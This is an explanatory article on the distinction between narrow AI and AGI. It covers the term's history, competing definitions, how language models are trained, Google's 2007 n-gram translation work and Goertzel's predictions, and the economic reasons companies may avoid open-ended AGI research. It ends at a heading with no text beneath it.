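# Narrow and General AI Research at Large Technology Companies, and Whether Text-Based Systems Can Lead to AGI

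## What do narrow AI, general AI and text-based AI mean?

Narrow AI performs one task, or works in one domain, and cannot take on unrelated tasks. A chess program is the usual example. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Large technology companies grew by using narrow AI for search ranking, advertising, translation and speech recognition, and several now intend to build AGI. Researchers disagree about whether narrow systems built for products can develop into general ones. They also disagree about whether language models can lead to AGI. These are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn mainly by predicting text. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel raised both questions in 2007, when he argued that Google was not building a general intelligence and that its culture of coding and masses of data would not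 produce one.

### Where the contrast comes from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. Goertzel did not know of it when, around 2002, he and his colleague Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book about ambitious AI projects. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Legg wrote with Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), dates his suggestion to 2001.

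The futurist Ray Kurzweil had already contrasted "narrow AI" with "strong AI". Goertzel and Pennachin kept "narrow" but dropped "strong", partly because its natural opposite, "weak", seemed a poor word for a chess program as good as IBM's Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI", a term from John Searle, for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.

Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* describes narrow AI as programs that show intelligence in one specialized area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or theorem proving. An AGI would solve complex problems in many domains, learn from its surroundings, and get better at new types of problems as it met them. It would also control itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings", though most later definitions do not require worries or feelings. Pennachin and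 Goertzel did not require unlimited breadth. They thought human intelligence was "not all that general" either, since most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation.

Much narrow AI work assumed that solving small problems in isolation contributes a good deal to solving the larger problem of general intelligence. In the same chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel argued that this was less true than most of their colleagues thought, because the best way to build one aspect of a mind by itself is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole. If they were right, a company could build many excellent narrow systems without coming much closer to AGI. They supported this with a general appeal to cognitive theory and practical experience, and admitted that none of the AGI projects in their own book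 had yet had much success. They also allowed that AGI might arrive by methods unrelated to any in the book.

A research community formed around the term soon afterwards. Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist who handled the logistics, held the first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and a full conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Goertzel recalled discovering at the workshop that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions and even projects, but kept quiet about them for fear of damaging their reputations. He wanted the conferences to separate the goal from any one approach to it. AGI in this usage refers to a goal rather than a particular technique, so the term does not exclude a search company's machine learning or a model of text. In their introduction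 to a later volume, Wang and Goertzel even treated the precise definition of AGI as part of what the field studies.

### Two definitions of AGI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition sets a single threshold based on paid work. When OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's principles in April 2026, he kept AGI in the mission but did not define it, writing only of "truly general AI" (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*).

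Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, took a different approach in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023). The paper reviews nine existing definitions of AGI and then classifies systems by performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. In the paper's framework, a general system covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and reaches a level by meeting its performance standard on most of them. The table lists the levels and some of the paper's examples.

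| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT (2023) |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
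| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaZero | None yet |

Stockfish, a modern chess engine, plays better than any person but can do nothing else, so it has the highest performance and the lowest generality. ChatGPT, as of September 2023, was general but performed at a much lower level. It wrote short essays and simple code competently, but did little better than an unskilled person on most tasks, including mathematics. Much stronger chatbots have come out since, and they have improved mostly in performance rather than generality.

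The charter and the levels can classify the same system differently. A system that could do most office work well but needed a person to approve every step would not be AGI under the charter, whose definition includes autonomy. Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, starting with a tool under full human control, and leave designers to choose how much to give a system. They also count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, whereas they read the charter's criterion of economic value as implying deployment. They require the ability to learn new skills, which the charter does not mention. It is unclear whether the charter covers physical work. Much economically valuable work is physical, but OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, and Morris and colleagues infer that the company does not mean to include it.

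They placed OpenAI's threshold at about their fourth level and Legg's older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, at the second. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that current language models were already AGI, which corresponds to the first level. Because "AGI" can refer to most of the levels on the scale, people who disagree about whether it has arrived may agree on all the facts about the machine.

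*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) argues that the two-axis scheme grades performance finely but generality hardly at all. It proposes several grades of generality, one of which requires an agent to operate across the majority of human cognitive domains. Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks belong in the test and what share of them a system must pass. This matters because performance "is only as general as the task set" (*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, 2026), and the person making the claim usually chooses the tasks.

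Later proposals try to specify in advance which tasks to test and which people to compare the AI with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and reports a score from 0 to 100%. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school on each of ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. No such test is generally accepted. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society, the association behind the AGI conferences, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition or a test.

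### General methods and general systems

A system is a particular trained program, and a method is the procedure that produced it. A method typically consists of a design for a neural network (a large web of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, called weights) and a rule for adjusting the weights. A general method can produce narrow systems. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning procedure to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go. The table therefore lists AlphaZero as narrow.

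The transformer, the type of network inside most current language models, can produce either a narrow system or a much broader one. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) cites a transformer that learned to predict the values a chess engine assigns to moves. It plays strong chess without any search, but it plays only chess. The same type of network, trained on a large body of text, can translate, summarize and write programs. The difference in breadth comes from the data and the task.

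A narrow training task may also yield a general system. In an interview with the science journalist George Musser, Agüera y Arcas argues that a language model, like a chess engine, learns one specific task, but predicting the next word requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and a model that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. Evidence from humans gives some reason for doubt. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people who lose language through brain damage can often still do mathematics and play chess, so language in humans is a separate faculty and not the root of the others. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models do not separate language from reasoning so cleanly. Only experiments on how these networks work inside can settle that claim.

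Much of the argument about technology companies depends on this distinction between systems and methods. Calling a company's products narrow describes its systems, but whether its research could lead to AGI depends on its methods. A method that engineers developed to improve translation may work far outside translation. It is a mistake, though, to credit a single system with all of a method's successes in different fields. The AGI Society warned against a version of this mistake in 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in the same week as the claims for Astra. A different, stronger internal model had found the proof, so it was not evidence of what Astra could do.

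Judging whether an AI system is narrow or general requires deciding what counts as part of the system. Companies run language models inside other software that supplies instructions, searches the web, executes code and checks answers. Burnell and colleagues would test the model and this software together, and they accept the awkward result that a model then becomes more intelligent when somebody improves the software around it, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Sunehag observes that when people say a model knows something, they sometimes mean the trained weights alone and sometimes the entire workflow, and that whether they are right can depend on which they mean.

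### How a language model is trained

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers make one in several steps.

Software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word may take three or four. The network receives the tokens so far and computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. A simple formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

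The next stage, pretraining, is the longest. It uses a very large collection of books, web pages and computer code. At each position in a document, the network produces its probabilities, and the program compares them with the token that actually comes next. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Developers can use so much text because the correct answers are already in it, so nobody has to label it.

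The error on each token is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. One bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. For example, suppose only four tokens can follow "She put the kettle on the", and a model gives "stove" a probability of 1/2, "hob" 1/4, "table" 1/8 and "counter" 1/8. If the document continues with "hob", the error is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. It would have been 1 bit for "stove" and 3 bits for "table". An untrained network that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens would have an error of 16 bits whichever token came next.

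Pretraining lowers the average loss but cannot bring it to zero. If the four words follow in those proportions, the average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, and no model can do better, because the writer's choice of word is not fully predictable. A model with no information about kettles, which gave each of the four words a probability of 1/4, would average 2 bits. Knowing where people put kettles therefore reduces the average loss by a quarter of a bit. The losses add up over a passage, so a model can reduce the total by capturing any regularity that helps with prediction, from spelling to subject matter.

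The model writes by repeating the same calculation. Each time, it computes probabilities for the next token, a selection rule picks one token according to those probabilities, and that token is added to the text.

After pretraining, a model can continue documents but does not reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may well produce a list of further questions, as a web page might. Developers therefore train it on examples of requests paired with good responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from a much smaller and more selective set of texts.

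The last stage is training on rewards, or reinforcement learning. The model generates complete answers, each of which is scored. The score may come from human preferences, usually through a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training then makes the choices that led to high-scoring answers more probable. This stage doesn't train the model to match the next token in existing text, so "it only predicts the next word" describes how a modern chatbot produces its output but omits part of how it learned.

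### Three senses of "text-based"

People call a system text-based for at least three reasons, and the reasons do not always go together.

In the strictest sense, a text-based AI model is one trained only on text, including computer code. Examples are OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and Meta's Llama 2 (2023). Anything such a model has learned about colours or falling objects comes from written descriptions.

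In a looser sense, a text-based model is one that learned mostly from text but also from images, sound or video. Google's Gemini models are multimodal in this way. Companies seldom publish the proportions, so "mostly" is often an outsider's estimate. Even a small share of images could matter to an argument about whether a model has any link between words and what they refer to.

In the remaining sense, a text-based system is one that people type to and that replies in writing, however it learned. The Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by written conversation, is text-based only in this sense. It requires both contestants to communicate in writing, including the human, who has a body and a childhood, but it doesn't restrict how the machine is trained. Pennachin and Goertzel regarded passing it as sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary. Conversely,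 a model trained only on text can hold a spoken conversation if other software converts the speech, and can operate a computer by writing commands and reading the output.

Anyone who claims that text-based AI can or cannot become general has to state which of these meanings they intend. The argument that words cannot convey what perception conveys applies to models trained only on text. It does not apply to a model that learned from video but answers in writing, so that model's success would not refute it. Reward training complicates even the strict sense. A model that writes programs, runs them and learns from which ones fail still handles only text, but it is learning from events in a working computer that no author wrote down beforehand.

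## Was Google trying to build a general intelligence in 2007?

Google used machine learning widely in 2007, but no good evidence has emerged that it had a serious AGI project. Co-founder Larry Page had said publicly that some of its staff were trying to build artificial intelligence. Goertzel, who visited the company that May, left convinced that nobody there was seriously working on AGI. He was probably right, but his claims about what Google's methods could never produce have held up less well.

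### What the founders said

At Google's Zeitgeist conference in London in May 2006, Page said that search was "only 5 percent of the way there". He wanted to build the ultimate search engine, which would understand everything in the world and return exactly the right answer at once. "Some people could call that artificial intelligence," he said. He added that many of Google's systems already used learning techniques, but he would not predict when the company would reach the goal, according to Rough Type's *Inside the Google mind*.

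Page went further in a February 2007 lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, where he said Google had some people who were "really trying to build artificial intelligence" on a large scale. The quotation comes from *Google Founder* (2007), a transcript James Bowery posted to a forum for the Hutter Prize, a text-compression contest. Page also said AI was closer than most people thought, a remark that *Google and AI* (Modha, 2007) also records.

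It is hard to tell from this how general a system Page had in mind. In the same lecture, he described AI as a search engine that gives the perfect answer to any query. That would require very broad knowledge, so the goal was ambitious, but a team making ordinary improvements to search results could have described its work the same way.

Page also expected AI to depend more on large amounts of computation than on clever algorithms. His argument started from human DNA, which he called a person's programming. The genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it fits into roughly 750 megabytes, or about 600 after compression by Page's figure. That is smaller than a modern operating system, and it has to include whatever instructions build the brain and start it up. Page concluded that the brain's algorithms were probably not very complicated.

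The genome puts a rough limit on how much innate design a brain can contain, but a short design can still be hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess. The argument also leaves out what people learn after birth. Bowery pointed out on the forum that a child also inherits, through language, observations that earlier generations had condensed into words. This is a stronger objection to Page's 600-megabyte figure than to his optimism about Google, because much of that inheritance was on the web, where Google had already indexed it.

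Sergey Brin, the other founder, remembered things differently. "I didn't pay attention to it at all, to be perfectly honest," he said of AI at Davos in January 2017, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google co-founder Sergey Brin* (2017). He had trained as a computer scientist in the 1990s, when, as he put it, everybody knew that AI didn't work. By 2017 Google Brain, the company's AI research project, affected all its main products, which surprised him. Brin was looking back over many years and talking mostly about neural networks, so he could have missed a small team with larger ambitions, but he could hardly have missed a major AGI programme.

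### Goertzel's visit

Goertzel gave a talk on AGI to Google researchers and engineers on May 30, 2007, and described the visit shortly afterwards in a blog post, *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007). Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, introduced him with a joke about rumours of a secret project, which Goertzel paraphrased from memory. In the joke, Page asked Norvig whether Google shouldn't be doing something about "Strong AI". Norvig's planning software did not extend far enough into the future, so he modified it and entered human-level intelligence for 2030. Within an hour, somebody had added the Macintosh version, due 90 days after that.

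Goertzel took the date half seriously, and suspected that a goal 23 years off was a way of calling it somebody else's problem. His post makes five claims that later events can test:

- Google was making no serious effort to build an AGI.
- It hired people for their programming rather than for their theories of intelligence.
- AGI is a conceptual problem about how cognition works, which good code and masses of data will not solve.
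- Companies grow large through practical work that makes money quickly, and the AI in that work is narrow.
- If Google ever got an AGI, it would buy it rather than build it.

He had little evidence for some of these. Apart from the joke and his conversations with staff, he relied on an unnamed friend who had interviewed for a job at Google and found the interviewers more interested in programming than in research. The friend predicted that Google would produce "some cute toolbox with smart algorithms" and a huge amount of raw data, interesting but far from AGI. Goertzel also disclosed a commercial interest. He ran a small AGI company, Novamente, and Google's lack of interest in AGI suited his business.

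In the comments on the post, one reader cited internal Google papers that listed having the world's top AI laboratory among the company's goals. Goertzel replied that in practice this meant narrow AI. Another reader complained that Google Translate, given text about a boat passing through a canal lock, had chosen the Spanish word for the lock on a door. This reader thought a company working on AGI would have translations that took account of context. But a secret AGI project might not have improved Google's public products, so the mistranslation is weak evidence that no such project existed.

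That September, Norvig gave his own view at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. *Google and Continuous Improvement*, a blogger's report of the talk, lists what he thought an AGI would need. It would have to use probabilistic first-order logic, a formal language that assigns probabilities to statements about objects and their relations. It would need to represent knowledge and solve problems hierarchically, breaking large problems into smaller ones. It would also have to learn over these representations from lots of data, efficiently and online, meaning continuously as new data came in.

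Part of this list is close to what Goertzel meant by a conceptual problem, because it concerns how a mind should represent what it knows. Norvig disagreed with him more about the pace of progress. He was used to predicting improvements of 1 or 2%, and thought people would recognize a great change only in hindsight. He had searched for papers containing "AI" and "unlike previous", found that researchers had been claiming breakthroughs in much the same way since 1968, and inferred that no major discovery was close. The search is weak evidence because it measured how researchers describe their work, not how well their programs perform.

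### Google's language models

Google had made much more progress with methods based on data than with methods based on logic. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, June 2007) described language models that the company had trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. These were n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences, and the largest contained 300 billion different sequences. The models helped a translation program choose between possible sentences. They had no neural network and could not answer questions or follow instructions.

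A statistical translator of that period had two main parts, a translation model and a language model. To translate a French sentence *f*, it looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*). The translation model supplied P(*f* | *e*), the probability that *e* would be translated into French as *f*, which it had learned from documents available in both languages. The language model supplied P(*e*), the probability of the English sentence by itself. For the Italian phrase "la casa blu", a translation model that matches words one by one may rate "the house blue" as highly as "the blue house". The translator then chooses "the blue house" because the language model gives it a higher probability, since English writers almost always use that order.

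An n-gram model estimates the probability of a sentence by multiplying together the probability of each word given the few words before it. It gets these probabilities from relative frequencies, so if "blue" follows "the" in one case out of a thousand, the estimate is 0.001. But many good sequences never occur in the training text. *Language Models*, a university lecture by Boyd-Graber (2011), uses a collection of three sentences, "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". A model that has counted pairs of words in these sentences gives "I like ham" a probability of zero, because "like" never follows "I" and a single zero makes the whole product zero.

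More text allows longer matches. Matt Mahoney, who replied to Bowery on the Hutter Prize forum, estimated that a gigabyte of text seldom contains an exact match for a sequence longer than about three words, while ten terabytes would allow matches of about five. But some sequences are missing from a text of any size, so researchers use "smoothing", which moves some probability from sequences that appear in the text to those that don't. The best method, Kneser-Ney smoothing, subtracts a fixed amount from each count and also considers how many different words a word can follow. "Angeles" is common but nearly always follows "Los", so a good model should give it a low probability after other words. Kneser-Ney required a lot of computation at Google's scale. Boyd-Graber counted five passes of distributed computation for it and three for Stupid Backoff, the substitute that Brants and colleagues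 proposed.

Stupid Backoff gives each word *w* a score *S* that depends on the preceding words, or history, *h*. With *C* for the number of times a sequence occurs in the training text, the rule is:

*S*(*w* | *h*) = *C*(*h*, *w*) / *C*(*h*), if the sequence *h*, *w* occurs at all

*S*(*w* | *h*) = 0.4 × *S*(*w* | *h*′), if it does not

Here *h*′ is the history without its first word. If no history is left, the program uses the word's overall frequency, *C*(*w*) divided by the number of tokens in the text. The 0.4 is a fixed penalty for each word dropped.

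A model with a history of three words might have to score possible endings for "She put the kettle on the". In this example, which uses invented counts, "kettle on the" occurs 200 times in the training text, "on the" a million times and "the" ten million times.

| Next word | Longest sequence found | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| stove | "kettle on the stove", 50 times | 50 / 200 | 0.25 |
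| campfire | "on the campfire", 100 times | 0.4 × 100 / 1,000,000 | 0.00004 |
| although | "the although", 50 times | 0.4 × 0.4 × 50 / 10,000,000 | 0.0000008 |

The phrase "kettle on the campfire" never appears in the model's training text, but the model still scores "campfire" fifty times higher than "although", which makes no sense there. The scores are not true probabilities, because they add up to more than 1. The words that follow "kettle on the" in the text account for all 200 occurrences, so their scores already total 1, and every word scored by backing off adds to that. Kneser-Ney avoids this by first lowering the scores of the words that were seen. The excess did little harm in translation, because the system only had to rank sentences.

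Brants and colleagues reported that the quality of Stupid Backoff approached that of Kneser-Ney as the training text grew. Boyd-Graber read their translation results as showing that it eventually overtook Kneser-Ney. Brants and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100% for how many short word sequences a translation shares with human translations. According to the summary in *Learning Machine Translation from In-domain and Out-of-domain Data* (Turchi, Goutte and Cristianini, 2012), quality rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, from billions to trillions, so each doubling of the text improved the score by about the same amount.

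Franz Och, one of Brants's co-authors, had given a figure for this two years earlier in his slides *Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2005), where he wrote that a language model needs "MORE" data. Doubling the news text used to train Google's Arabic–English language model added about half a point of BLEU. At that rate, going from 75 million words to 18 billion, nearly eight doublings, adds about four points. Another four points would take more than 4 trillion words. Doubling the translated text added 2.5 points, but translated text is much scarcer.

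Steady gains of this kind made data look like a dependable way to improve products, but they did not make the system more general. In their own experiments on Chinese, Turchi and colleagues found that each doubling of the United Nations documents used for training added about 2.1 points on other United Nations documents but only 0.6 on other kinds of text. An n-gram table also stores a separate count for each sequence of words, so its counts for phrases about kettles don't improve its estimates for phrases about teapots, and it cannot connect words that are further apart than its longest sequence.

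Later researchers have tried counting on a much larger scale. *Infini-gram* (2024) counted sequences of any length in a collection of a trillion tokens, and found that the counts help improve neural language models. *The COUNT* (2026) uses Stupid Backoff, with the same factor of 0.4, alongside a neural model. Counting is still used as a supplement because it takes little compute, but nobody has made a general system out of it.

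### "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data"

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, all at Google, later turned this experience into a general argument in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They contrasted physics, where short formulas explain a great deal, with language, where even an incomplete grammar of English runs to over 1,700 pages. They argued that language researchers should therefore make use of data and stop acting as if their goal were an elegant theory. In their experience, "simple models and a lot of data" invariably beat more elaborate models with less data.

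"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" argues that translation and speech recognition succeeded first because people already do these tasks every day and leave records of them, such as the translated proceedings of the European Union. People don't routinely label the parts of speech in sentences, so experts have to prepare those examples by hand. Writing knowledge down in formal logic costs even more. Project Halo spent $10,000 a page to encode part of a chemistry textbook.

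"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" argued that memorizing is a good policy when there are enough examples. The translation systems of the time consisted mostly of stored phrases, and their designers added general rules only where rules worked better, as with dates and numbers. There are infinitely many possible sentences, but people care about a finite number of distinctions, and a billion examples may cover most of those that matter for a given task. The paper cited a program that filled in a hole in one photograph with pieces of others. With the same algorithm, it gave poor results when it had thousands of photographs to draw on and quite good ones when it had millions.

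"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" is about particular tasks and does not predict that more data will produce AGI. It treats the interpretation of meaning as an open scientific problem. For example, a program that finds "HP" in a table still has to determine whether it means Hewlett-Packard or the drilling company Helmerich & Payne. The article also rejects the idea that researchers must choose between hand-written grammars and n-grams. It praises a system that answered a question about vegetables by combining two statements from the web: that kale is high in calcium and that calcium helps prevent osteoporosis. This method is close to the probabilistic logic on Norvig's 2007 list.

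Much of the advice in "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" has lasted, particularly the advice to learn from unlabelled data because there is so much more of it than labelled data. Language models do this in pretraining. The paper was wrong about how to represent the data. It recommended keeping all the detail instead of summarizing it in a fixed set of numbers, and it favored words over abstract representations that don't correspond to them. Neural language models summarize their training text in a fixed set of weights and learn such abstract representations.

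### How Goertzel's claims turned out

Goertzel was probably right that Google had no serious AGI project. The main evidence against him is Page's remark about "some people", but nothing Norvig said in 2007 or Google published on translation suggests a programme aimed at general intelligence. Goertzel's opinion of Google's hiring is harder to check, since it came mostly from one friend's interview. Even if it was accurate, he was too quick to assume that coders would contribute little to research on intelligence. Stupid Backoff was a crude idea that worked because Google's engineers could count sequences across a very large number of machines, and that kind of skill became more valuable to AI research as models grew.

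Goertzel's most important claim was that code and data would not solve a conceptual problem, and the record on it is mixed. Counting n-grams never led to a general system, as he would have expected. That took a different method, the transformer, which Google's own researchers introduced in 2017. But the transformer came from work on translation, not from a theory of cognition, and it succeeded because of the large-scale coding and masses of data that Goertzel thought were the wrong focus. By 2023 Norvig considered the resulting models AGI, while Goertzel still denied that language models could reach AGI by themselves. On even a modest definition of generality, Goertzel underestimated Google's approach. Page's forecast has proved more accurate, although the transformer is itself a clever algorithm.

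Google did grow rich through narrow AI, and the products that Brin listed in 2017 (search, photos and advertising) show that it kept using its research this way. But this explains how a company becomes large better than it explains what the company can afford afterwards, and Goertzel himself thought that an AGI project would cost Google a trivial share of its resources. A large company might still have other reasons to avoid such a project.

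The prediction that Google would buy an AGI came closest to a direct test in January 2014, when the company bought DeepMind, the London laboratory that Shane Legg had co-founded. Reports put the price between $400 million and $500 million (AFP, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, 2014). DeepMind's one-page website said it built "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms". Page led the deal himself, according to a report quoted in Payne's *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (2014). Facebook had wanted the company too. Google made the better offer, according to USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014). *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google also agreed to set up an ethics board.

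Some observers still thought Google had made the purchase for its products. Kopytoff (2014), in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, presented it as a step towards predicting what people want before they search for it. Google probably had both purposes, but by 2014 it was at least willing to pay for research on general methods, a willingness Goertzel had not found there in 2007.

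DeepMind had no AGI to sell, so the purchase does not strictly confirm his prediction. Google bought researchers who hoped to build one and then paid for their work, which makes it difficult to say whether anything they produced later was bought or built. The transformer came from Google's existing research groups, not from DeepMind. A commenter on Goertzel's 2007 post had made the more modest guess that Google would avoid risks and buy emerging technology once others had proved it, often just to get the people. The report that Payne quoted in 2014 likewise described the DeepMind deal as largely a purchase of talent.

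## Why would a large company avoid open-ended research on general intelligence?

Open-ended research on general intelligence isn't aimed at a product or fixed task. A large company can think such research might succeed and still have sound commercial reasons not to pay for it. Goertzel blamed Google's culture of coding, but economists have described incentives that would lead a company to avoid this research whatever its staff believed about minds. These incentives are strongest if a general system is far off and worth nothing until it is finished, and weaker if partial progress already improves products.

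### The incentives

Distant returns are worth less than near ones because a company could invest the money elsewhere in the meantime. If it can earn 10% a year on other projects, a promise of $100 next year is worth about $91 today, and a promise of $100 in twenty years about $15. Managers may look even less far ahead because investors judge them every quarter. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes a skew in companies' AI safety research to the profit motive and quarterly earnings calls. Much of that research concerns testing models before release, and little concerns problems such as bias afterwards. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because companies' better access to unreleased models could also explain the skew.

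Rivals capture part of the benefit of basic research, which economists call a spillover. A company that discovers a better learning method pays for all of the research, but its competitors can read the paper, hire the researchers or learn that the idea works. Copying has become easier in one respect. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences and found that the share of experimental papers with openly available code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. But many companies keep their most valuable work secret. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), covers 95 notable AI models from 2025, and developers released 80 of them without their training code.

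Competition can also push a company toward short-term research. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) describes a model by the economists Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus in which firms race for the discoveries that pay soonest and neglect lines of research with larger long-term benefits. But competition would give a company a reason to pursue AGI if it believed that a rival was a few years from building one and that the winner would take most of the market.

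Product metrics favor small, measurable gains. A company with a popular website can show a new version to a random sample of users and the old version to the rest, then find out within weeks which gets more clicks. Research on general intelligence has no comparable measure. An early general system would probably choose advertisements less well than a program that engineers had tuned for years to do only that, so it would fail the test. This gives researchers who want a promotion a reason to work on advertisements instead.

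A successful new product may displace the one that earns a company most of its money. A search engine sells advertising next to lists of links, and a system that answered questions directly might have less space for adverts. An established search company would therefore gain only the difference between the new profits and the old ones, while a start-up would gain all of the new profits. This "replacement effect" is similar to the "innovator's dilemma", which Klinger and colleagues describe as favouring small steps along an established path over radical alternatives. The replacement effect deters a company only if the company can keep the new product off the market. If a rival will launch it anyway, the company loses its old profits in either case, so they are no longer a reason to delay.

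An established brand also has more to lose from a public failure. Suppose a system gives an absurd or harmful answer once in 100,000 replies. A start-up that answers 10,000 questions a day will have one such failure about every ten days, and few people will notice. A company that answers a billion a day will have 10,000 failures daily, in front of journalists, regulators and the customers of its older products. This risk is more a reason to delay release, as with Google's unreleased chatbots, than to avoid research. But a company that doesn't expect to release a system has less reason to fund its development. Concern about reputation may also affect the research itself. Google opposed the publication of a paper, co-written by its own ethics researchers, that criticised large language models. Klinger and colleagues take this as a sign that companies have strong incentives to play down the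 weaknesses of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

### A worked comparison

The figures in this example are invented. A company can spend $10 million on a better way to choose advertisements, with an 80% chance of adding $20 million a year to its profits for five years. At a discount rate of 10%, that added profit is worth about $76 million today. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an expected benefit of about $61 million, or about $51 million after the cost.

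It can also spend $1 billion on an AGI project with a 1% chance of success. Success would come in twenty years and create $1 trillion of value, of which the company would keep 20% while rivals and customers got the rest. The expected gain is:

*p* × *s* × *V* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ + *B* − *C*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *s* the share the company keeps, *V* the total value, *r* the discount rate and *t* the number of years. *B* is the value today of any useful by-products, and *C* is the cost. With no by-products, the expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.2 × $1 trillion / 1.1²⁰, or about $297 million. After subtracting the $1 billion cost, the company should expect to lose about $703 million, even though the total value is a thousand times the cost.

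Changing any one of the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Assumption changed | Expected benefit today | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $297 million | −$703 million |
| 4% chance of success, not 1% | $1,189 million | +$189 million |
| Company keeps 80% of the value, not 20% | $1,189 million | +$189 million |
| Success in 7 years, not 20 | $1,026 million | +$26 million |
| Discount rate of 3%, not 10% | $1,107 million | +$107 million |
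| By-products worth $800 million today | $1,097 million | +$97 million |

The replacement effect, by contrast, lowers the expected benefit. If AGI would destroy a search business worth $100 billion at that date, the company's prize falls from $200 billion to $100 billion, and the expected benefit halves to $149 million. If a rival would have built the AGI anyway, the prize is again the full $200 billion, because the company would lose the search business either way.

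An AGI project expected only to break even is less attractive than the advertising project, which returns about $6 for each dollar spent. The AGI project would need a 20% chance of success to match that return. This comparison matters only if the two projects compete for something scarce, such as the best engineers. A company with enough money and staff should fund both if it expects a gain from each.

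The company may not have to commit the whole billion at once. Suppose a $100 million pilot has a 10% chance of a promising result, after which another $900 million buys a 10% chance of AGI. The overall chance is still 1%, but the company usually stops after the pilot, so its expected spending is only $190 million. If we ignore any delay, its expected gain is now $107 million. This works only if the pilot can distinguish a promising approach from a hopeless one, which is difficult when nobody knows what an early stage of AGI should look like.

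Past experiments can support the estimate for advertising, but the 1% for AGI is a guess. Changing it to 4% would change the result, and a company has no good way to tell which figure is right. An enthusiast and a sceptic could therefore use the same formula to make credible business cases for opposite decisions.

### Google's own account

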